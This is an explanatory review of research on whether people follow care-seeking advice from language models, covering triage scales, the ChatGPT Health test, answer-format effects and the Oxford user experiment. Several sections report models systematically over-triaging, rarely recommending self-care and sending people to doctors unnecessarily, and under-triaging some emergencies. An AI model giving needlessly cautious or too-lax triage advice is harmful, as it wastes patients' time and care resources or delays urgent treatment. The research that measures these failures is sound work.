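# Whether patients follow care advice from language models, and why good advice may not mean better health

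## What a care recommendation is and what has to happen before it affects health

A care recommendation is advice about where a person with symptoms should seek help and how soon. Family doctors, nurses on telephone lines and health websites have given this kind of advice for years. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now give it to anyone who describes their symptoms. Researchers know a good deal about how often the models' advice is correct, much less about what people do after reading it, and even less about whether their health improves.

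Most headaches pass without treatment, but one that reaches full strength within seconds can be the first sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill or disable a person who does not reach hospital quickly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public consulted LLMs about written cases. Two participants described the symptoms of such a bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

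### Levels of care, and two ways to get them wrong

Each of those replies contains a disposition, meaning a recommended level and urgency of care. Triage is deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Bean and colleagues recruited participants in the UK and used a scale of five dispositions that matches the services British patients can choose from.

| Disposition | When it is the right choice |
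| --- | --- |
| Self-care | The person can manage the condition without expert help |
| Routine appointment with a general practitioner | The person needs expert advice, but not urgently |
| Urgent primary care | A professional should see the person urgently, but the person does not need specialised hospital treatment |
| Accident and emergency department | The person needs hospital treatment |
| Ambulance | The person needs treatment on the way to hospital |

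A disposition does not depend on a diagnosis. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care before anyone knows the cause. The headache's sudden onset is likewise reason enough to go to hospital, and the advice to go was good even if a scan then finds nothing.

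Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, such as sending the person with the sudden headache to a dark room. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending someone with a common cold to an emergency department. Under-triage can delay treatment until it no longer works, while over-triage wastes time and money, fills waiting rooms, and can frighten people needlessly. Bean and colleagues reported the two separately because their consequences differ. Reducing one can also increase the other. A tool that sent everybody to hospital would never under-triage anyone, but it would be useless. Kopka and colleagues describe a milder version of this in older symptom-checking programs, which tend to be cautious and so make people seek care more often than they need to.

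Most of the 19 studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed used three levels rather than five, a few used only two (such as emergency or not), and one used six. If a tool recommends a routine appointment for something the person could treat at home, that counts as an error on the five-level scale but not on a scale that only separates emergencies from non-emergencies.

### Chatbots, symptom checkers and nurses

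Much of the best evidence on what people do with care advice comes from tools older than LLMs, so it helps to know how the tools differ.

A general chatbot answers questions on any subject. The person decides what to mention and when to stop. The model writes a new reply each time, and the disposition can appear anywhere in it. A small change in the person's wording can change the advice, as in the two headache messages.

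A symptom checker is a purpose-built program that asks set questions and returns possible conditions and a recommended level of care. A well-known example is NHS 111 online, which the UK's National Health Service launched in 2017. Many symptom checkers follow hand-written rules, and developers built most of them without language models. Because the program controls the interview, it will ask how fast a headache came on if sudden headache is on its list of danger signs, even if the person didn't think that worth mentioning. But it can only ask the questions its designers included.

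A nurse on a telephone line also leads the interview, but can depart from the script. The nurse can hear slurred speech or panic, notice that an answer makes no sense, and ask again. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, the physician Sumant Ranji argues that clinicians train to draw a usable history out of unstructured and incomplete information, whereas LLMs do well when somebody has already organized the facts.

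Findings about one kind of tool therefore apply only partly to another. Once a person has decided to go to hospital, the journey, the wait and the bill are much the same whichever tool gave the advice, so records from symptom checkers and telephone lines are fairly informative about what happens after that decision. They are of little use for understanding the conversation with a chatbot. They may also be misleading about trust, since a person might believe a nurse and doubt a web form, or argue with a chatbot until it gives a more welcome answer.

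Kopka and colleagues expect symptom checkers and LLMs to merge to some degree, with symptom checkers serving as a way into an LLM and LLM applications borrowing rules and medical knowledge bases. General chatbots are also getting access to more medical information. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so the model may have information that the person with the headache did not type.

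### From the question to the person's health

For the chatbot to do the person with the headache any good, eight things have to happen, in this order.

1. The person opens the tool. They may go to bed instead, in which case the quality of the model's advice makes no difference.
2. The person describes the problem. They may type "bad headache" and leave out that it came on within seconds, which is the detail that matters most.
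3. The model recommends a disposition. It may pick the wrong level, even from a full description.
4. The person understands the recommendation. They may read a long reply that mentions both migraine and bleeding, and come away with migraine.
5. The person forms an intention. They may understand perfectly well that they should go to hospital and still decide to see how things are in the morning.
6. The person acts. They may mean to go and then find that nobody can drive them or stay with the children.
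7. The person gets care. They may wait for hours in a crowded department, or see a doctor who sends them home without a scan.
8. The person's health changes, or does not. Treatment may come too late, or the headache may be one that would have gone away by itself.

A failure at one step can cancel the benefit of the steps before it. But people can sometimes make up for an earlier error. Someone who ignores bad advice has made the right choice, and Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from the model's mistakes.

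Many people don't take even the first step, which is to consult the tool they are offered. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Randomly chosen patients got free access to an LLM chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of them used it. These patients had already booked a doctor, so they had less reason to ask a chatbot than someone alone at night with a new symptom.

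This section distinguishes use, following and influence. *Use* means that a person who could consult the tool did so. *Following* means doing what the tool advised. Researchers may learn of it from people's stated intentions, their later reports of what they did, or their health records, and it matters a great deal which of these a study relies on. *Influence* means that the advice changed what the person did. Suppose the person with the headache had already asked a neighbour for a lift to hospital, then consulted the chatbot, which also advised going. That person followed the advice but was not influenced by it. A recommendation can make health better or worse only through influence, which a count of the people who followed the advice does not measure.

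### Who receives the advice

The headache case involves a patient-mediated decision, in which the patient alone receives the model's advice and decides what to do. In a clinician-mediated decision, a health professional receives the advice and decides what reaches the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of this second kind. The researchers randomised 103 clusters of clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without being doctors, to work with or without help from an LLM, and analysed more than 9,000 patient encounters. A trained person, rather than the patient, had to find the tool, describe the symptoms to it and interpret its reply, and could reject both good and bad suggestions.

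Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other. Some cases fall between the two. In the Chinese experiment, patients read the chatbot's advice on their own and then took it to a consultation, where a doctor made the final decisions about tests and prescriptions.

### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's newest count, which appears in IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese news report from July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the share at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or somewhat over 200 million people. If OpenAI counted the same thing both times, the number grew by up to half in six months. Both totals cover all kinds of health questions, from laboratory results to diets, and OpenAI does not say how many of the questions are about where to seek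 care.

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults whether they used chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% did so for at least one. A quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. Among people who use chatbots at all, 29% used them for that decision (Pew Research Center, 2026). A poll by the health policy organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), similarly found that 32% of US adults had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year.

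Fifteen percent of American adults is roughly 40 million people. But Pew asked whether they *ever* use a chatbot this way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they do or how ill they were when they did. In a survey by the polling company YouGov, only 8% of Americans said they turn first to AI tools for health information or advice.

Chatbot users also differ from patients as a whole. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over, who are more likely to be seriously ill. That gap may be closing. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports that some of the biggest increases in use were among adults aged 45 and older. Users are also often asking on someone else's behalf. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million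 messages a week in October about health care for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter describing her father's headache may leave out a detail that he would have mentioned.

### Why the recommendation gets most of the attention

The model's recommendation is the easiest of the eight steps to test. In an afternoon, a researcher can test a model on hundreds of vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. Following hundreds of people to hospital and afterwards takes months and requires permission to see their records.

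*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies and concluded that the evidence comes mainly from evaluations of the models' output and from people's reports of their own views and use. Only about half of the studies had human participants, and half of those had about 100 or fewer. In most of the studies without participants, people only rated the chatbot's output or supplied material for comparison.

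Companies describe their products in the same terms. When OpenAI brought improved health responses to the free version of ChatGPT in June, it claimed that the free model now performs about as well as its most advanced ones on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Nearly all users in the Pew survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, but users usually cannot tell whether they would have been just as healthy without it.

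There is little regulation, and it mostly concerns what a tool is and what it tells people. Some symptom checkers comply with American and European rules for medical devices, but Kopka and colleagues found no certification process for tools that help people decide where to seek care. General-purpose chatbots do not go through the review required of medical products before sale. Chen and colleagues describe developers' guardrails, which steer a model towards disclaimers and referrals to a doctor, as a self-imposed substitute. A California law from October 2025 prohibits AI companies from using wording or design that implies a licensed professional is providing the care.

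A better recommendation does not always lead to a better decision. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, which used models from 2024, the models alone chose the right disposition more often, on average, than people who had the same models to help them.

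## How the quality of a recommendation is scored

Researchers score a model's recommendations by comparing them with the dispositions clinicians chose. The clinicians write a set of vignettes, or collect real cases, and judge which level of care each one needs. When they disagree, they usually talk until they agree on one answer. Researchers then give each case to the model, record the level it recommends, and count exact matches, under-triage and over-triage. Accuracy is the share of exact matches.

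The score depends heavily on which cases are in the set. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel used 45 posts from a website where people ask doctors questions, and corrected only the typing errors. Two physicians agreed on the right level of care for each case. The mix of symptoms matched what people usually bring to such tools, so only two cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor, and 13 needed only self-care. On this set, a program that always answered "see a doctor" would score 67%.

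Accuracy also hides the direction of the errors. Suppose two models answer the same ten vignettes.

| Correct disposition | Cases | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department | 2 | Both right | Sends both to a routine appointment |
| Routine appointment | 4 | All right | All right |
| Self-care | 4 | Two right, sends two to a routine appointment | All right |
| Accuracy | 10 | 80% | 80% |

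Model A sends two people to unnecessary appointments, while Model B's errors could lead to two deaths. Model B's under-triage rate is 20% if the denominator is all ten cases and 100% if it is the two emergencies. Published studies use both denominators, so it helps to check which one a headline figure uses.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known triage score of 2026 is for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI first released on January 7. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), in which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues answer their reviewers, describes the study's design in detail.

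The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results and vital signs. The team then turned each of the 60 versions into 16 variants, for a total of 960 prompts, by varying the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In each prompt, the team told the tool to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

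Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted only one level in half of the vignettes, the "clear" cases, and either of two neighbouring levels in the other half.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the clear emergencies, always by choosing C. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the clear home-care cases, a figure that Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) cite in *CARE-BENCH*. That rate was 34.4% when the tool had the measurements and 95.3% when it didn't. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom at home have no blood results to give it.

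The tool did much better on other cases. Its responses to the borderline cases were acceptable 96% of the time, and all 128 were correct in an extra test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). Its errors came in cases where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, its response identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but treated this as insufficient proof of respiratory failure and recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

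When a relative played down the symptoms, the tool changed its answer more often, but only in borderline cases, where the share of changed answers rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The tool's stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. A banner with a suicide crisis line appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes in which patients described suicidal thoughts, and it appeared less reliably when the patient had thought of a method than when they had not.

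The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 responses, all to variants of just four vignettes. Each vignette described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer objected that the variants hardly changed the tool's answers, so running 16 of them did not amount to 16 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small. Mount Sinai nevertheless told the public in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

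### Errors that depend on the answer format

The prompts in the ChatGPT Health test told the tool to reply with a letter, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. People don't normally ask a chatbot to reply with a letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far such instructions cause the errors.

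The researchers began with 17 cases of their own. For an asthma emergency, they asked five models for either a multiple-choice letter or an ordinary written reply, 25 times each. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, but all three recommended emergency care in all 25 written replies. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

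A more careful test did not support that conclusion. The team rewrote the 60 original vignettes in words a patient might use, without adding or removing any facts, and gave them to six models. Two LLM judges assigned each written reply to one of the four levels. The table shows how many of 12 replies recommended the emergency department in the four vignettes that the 51.6% is based on. It gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

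| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's wording, written reply | Patient's wording, letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Written replies scored worse than letter answers here. But every reply counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges were told to score only the main recommendation, so they marked this as C. A physician on the team considered the sampled replies to these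 cases safe, and doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

The format can therefore raise or lower the score. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found the same in three smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect. Multiple choice lowered one model's accuracy and raised that of the other two, though one of the two increases was not statistically clear. The researchers could tell from a model's internal activity as it read a case whether the case was an emergency, about equally well in both formats. This suggests that the format mostly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

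This makes the 51.6% a less reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The estimate was already weak because it rests on two conditions, and the correct answer for one of them is now in dispute.

But the format cannot explain everything ChatGPT Health got wrong. In the asthma vignette with measurements, the six other models chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12 under the original instructions. ChatGPT Health chose a doctor within two days in 13 of its 16 variants of that vignette. Its other 15 asthma errors were in the symptom-only version. The comparison is rough because the other models were tested on only one variant, but ChatGPT Health got that variant wrong too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI does not offer it in their region, so we don't know how it would have answered in its own words.

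The dispute over format has little effect on two other findings. The crisis banner is separate from the letter the model chooses. The format could in principle cause the over-triage of home-care cases, but tests that let models write freely also find a good deal of such over-triage.

### Whether the advice is clear and comes at the right time

A single letter is unambiguous, unlike many real replies. OpenAI's test, HealthBench, scores whole replies. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, its 5,000 synthetic conversations are based on types of situation listed by 262 physicians, and each reply is scored against a rubric, or checklist, of what a good answer should contain. Emergency referral is one of the main themes. Hua and colleagues point out that a reply can do well on this kind of test and still reassure, refer or ask questions at the wrong moment.

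They give the example of a user who wrote only about feeling dizzy and wanting to know what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 if the dizziness came with any of more than a dozen other symptoms. It then listed common causes and finally asked several questions. Each part is reasonable, but the right next step was to ask the questions, and a dizzy person would have to read to the end to find them.

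CARE-Bench, a test by Hua and colleagues, scores the next step that a model's reply communicates. They reconstructed 500 cases from medical conversations and other exchanges between patients and clinicians, and divided what the patient says into up to three stages. After each stage, the model replies to everything the patient has said so far. GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending urgent care.

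The team tested eleven models on 269 stages it had kept back for the final test. With no special instructions, the models chose the right step 33% to 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46% to 64%. The models' main weakness was giving advice too early. When the right step was to ask for more information, they did so only 19% of the time, or 34% with the instruction. They did better once the patient had disclosed everything, averaging 74% with the instruction.

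These models' results also show that the ten-vignette example is realistic. Without the instruction, Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout had almost the same accuracy (51.3% and 50.9%), but Gemini Flash Lite failed to recommend urgent care in 6% of the cases that needed it, and Llama 4 Scout in 37%. Although every model could write freely, the panel recognised only 55% of self-care cases. Its most common error in these cases was to recommend a doctor.

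GPT-5.5 helped write the cases, classified the replies and was one of the models tested. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications, and one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The team also limited the length of replies, which may have cut off the recommendation in up to 9% of them. The ranking of individual models is therefore less certain than the finding that nearly all of them give advice too soon.

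### Physicians and nurses as a yardstick

An accuracy of 90% means little unless we know how clinicians would do on the same cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put three yes-or-no questions to ten physicians and five models: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority answer of three physicians counted as correct.

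On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians had an advantage because each physician's vote helped decide the correct answer. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, while keeping the medical facts the same. When the tone was more emotional, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. Because a rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, the team repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 across all the rewrites, including some that changed or removed the patient's gender. These are old models, and newer ones may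 be less affected, but a standard set of vignettes, all written in the same neutral style, would not reveal this problem.

Nurses on telephone lines handle variation between callers partly by following written guidelines. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which a language model does the same. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint from the note a nurse writes during a call, and picks one of 314 guidelines. It then answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood. The questions are in order of urgency, and a fixed rule, rather than the model, selects the level of care attached to the first "yes".

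On 566 written scenarios with 14 possible dispositions, this system scored 0.95, while the same model (GPT-5.2) scored 0.47 when asked directly. Over-triage fell from 44% of cases to 2% with the system. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system scored 0.98 and a panel of five expert nurses scored 0.944.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.47 overstates how bad the model's own judgement is. With 14 dispositions, many errors are small, and the model scored 0.67 when it had to choose between only five levels of urgency. The publisher of the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, each to test one guideline question, so the "right" answer is whatever the guideline prescribes. A model that had never seen the guideline had to guess its cutoffs. Accuracy rose to 0.90 when the researchers pasted the relevant guideline into the prompt, so most of the gain came from having the text rather than from the question-by-question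 procedure.

The full system scored only 0.41 and 0.58 on two sets of vignettes from other researchers. Clinical experts thought these vignettes lacked the detail needed to apply a guideline, and the system could not ask for more. Janiszewski and colleagues have shown that a model can reliably apply a triage rule to a complete note.

### How recent models score

In their 2025 review, Kopka and colleagues found accuracies between 57.8% and 76.0% for LLMs, and between 47.3% and 62.4% for laypeople deciding without help. Symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, so an average would be of little use for judging any particular product.

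Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 cases and found no overall improvement in accuracy with newer versions. The best model, o1-mini, reached 74% accuracy. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, accuracy rose considerably across the earliest versions and changed little from GPT-4 onwards.

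Kopka and Feufel then tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their average accuracy was 63.3%, slightly below the 67% that a program would score by always answering "see a doctor". The models recognised only 13.4% of self-care cases, and across all the prompts in the study, 88% of errors were advice to seek more urgent care than necessary. GPT-5.2 Thinking almost never recommended self-care and scored 52%, well below the 71% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking. When the models were asked to compare each case with typical ones and imagine the result of their advice, average recognition of self-care cases rose to 29.8%, but the change made no real difference to GPT-5.2. With the ordinary prompt, the models recognised both emergencies every time, though two cases are far too few to establish safety.

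Studies of single specialties have mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, 8%, 16% and 22% of their responses, respectively, understated the urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified 27 of 28 emergencies but only 8 of 28 cases at the second-lowest level of urgency. Its overall accuracy was 59.8%.

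OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1, so a newer model may not give better triage advice, even if it is better at most other things. The studies also use different cases, scales and scoring rules, so the difference between GPT-5.2 Thinking's 52% on general complaints and ChatGPT-5.5's 77% on breathing problems doesn't show that the newer model is better.

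### What the user would have typed, and what they would do next

In all of these tests, someone other than the user with the symptom decided what the model would read. Even the website posts that Kopka and Feufel used were written to doctors. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy vignettes made the task easier, so the error rate with real users is probably higher. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out and get things wrong, but a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. Simulating the patient with another LLM does not resolve this disagreement, because Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated patients nor medical exam questions predicted how well real people did with the models.

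A single reply is often only the start of the advice. Of the written replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% recommended more urgent care only under a condition that the patient had to check or watch for, and 37% included at least one direct question. The researchers want future tests to include scripted answers to the model's questions, so that it can get more information before it makes a recommendation.

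Even with scripted answers, the score would not reflect what the patient does with the advice. In the ketoacidosis case, the models told the patient to check their ketones and go to hospital if the reading was high. The model would get the same score whether the patient followed this advice within minutes or, without test strips, waited until morning.

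## What is lost in the conversation between patient and model

Patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of the four LLM studies in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues. The Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues, which produced the two headache conversations, came closer. Its participants acted out written cases, but they chose what to tell the model, read its replies and made the decision themselves.

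### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the level of care the patient needed. The cases included a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists. The scenarios also contained details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered. In the brain-bleed case, for example, the patient is a 20-year-old engineering student whose headache starts at the cinema on a Friday night.

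Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, most often the NHS's. Each participant did up to two cases, giving 600 answers per group. For each case, they picked one of the five dispositions and named the conditions that had led them to it.

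The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right disposition, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right disposition, participants using the model | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
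| Relevant condition, in the participant's answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

On their own, the models chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants who used the models did clearly worse than that, and no better than the control group. They were also less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

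The fall from about 95% to under 35% was in naming the illness, and people can choose the right level of care without knowing its name. The gap in choosing the level of care was much smaller, at about 12 percentage points or a little more, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The models' own advice on the level of care was wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so participants who followed it would have chosen wrongly that often even if nothing had been lost in the conversations.

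The control group had the NHS website, a good free alternative to the chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. With 600 answers per group, the researchers could also have missed a real difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

Most people in the experiment picked the wrong level of care, and they tended to pick one that was not urgent enough. When newer models get vignettes wrong, they usually pick care that is too urgent. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the controls, but this could be chance. GPT-4o's users did no better than the controls, yet they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

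### Details that never reached the model

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions on the doctors' lists. The models mentioned at least one of these conditions in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they read the whole scenario. The researchers concluded that necessary information was not getting from the user to the model.

They then read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can point towards gallstones. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as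 whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One participant seems to have held details back on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them.

The two headache conversations are also partly a case of missing information. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues fairly present the pair as an extreme example of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but the messages differed in a fact that a doctor would have made sure to ask about. The advice to lie down in a dark room was dangerous even without any mention of a sudden onset, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can be a sign of meningitis.

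Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's raw complaint and the tidy written case that a model gets in most tests. Doctors close that gap by taking a history, which means asking the patient questions before the examination. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the opening message straight away skips this stage. Hua and colleagues found that much newer models also do this.

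People may also say less because they are talking to a machine. Moritz Reis, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, and colleagues tested this in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions* (*Nature Health*). They asked 500 people to write simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the doctor. The effect appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

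A difference of 27 characters is about five words, but that can be enough to hold an important detail, such as "came on within seconds", which takes 22. The researchers suspect that people leave out details particular to their case because they expect a machine to overlook them and match the case to a standard pattern. They recommend that chatbots show users an example of a good description and ask for whatever is missing. The study judged written reports rather than whole conversations, so it measures how much information is missing before a chatbot asks any questions. A chatbot that asks good questions might recover most of it.

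### Correct suggestions that never reached the answer

In the Oxford experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' answers included one. So in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer included none. This happened more often than the model failing to mention one.

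Participants had trouble choosing between the model's suggestions. A model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were relevant. Participants then listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Some of this loss comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance. Someone who cut two or three suggestions down to one could easily drop the right one without misunderstanding anything. But the researchers scored the control group the same way, and the controls did better, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the loss.

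The replies often made the choice harder. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that they frequently combined good and poor recommendations. In two of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it wrote almost entirely about a side issue in the user's message, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

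Participants lacked medical knowledge, so they had to judge the advice by other signs. Two seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better. In a case of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

There is no obvious way to measure whether a chatbot communicates well. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes an attempt to rate the Oxford conversations on a scale designed for doctors, covering qualities such as sensitivity and the absence of hostility. The two raters sometimes disagreed about how the scale applied to a chatbot. When a model failed to reply, one rater attributed this to a technical fault and the other marked it as hostile.

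### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers rely on substitutes. Bean and colleagues checked two common ones against their results with people.

MedQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and tested the three models on them. The models usually reached the pass mark of roughly 60%. Their exam scores were higher than participants' disposition accuracy in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than their accuracy in naming conditions in all 30.

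The researchers found that the model's exam scores were largely unrelated to how well its users did. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. If people had done better in the cases where the model scored higher, the exam scores could have been useful even if they were too high.

The other substitute was a simulated patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

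That disposition score is almost the same as the models' own 56.3%, so little was lost in the conversation. One likely reason is that an LLM playing a patient is still good at picking out the symptoms that matter, regardless of its instructions about medical knowledge.

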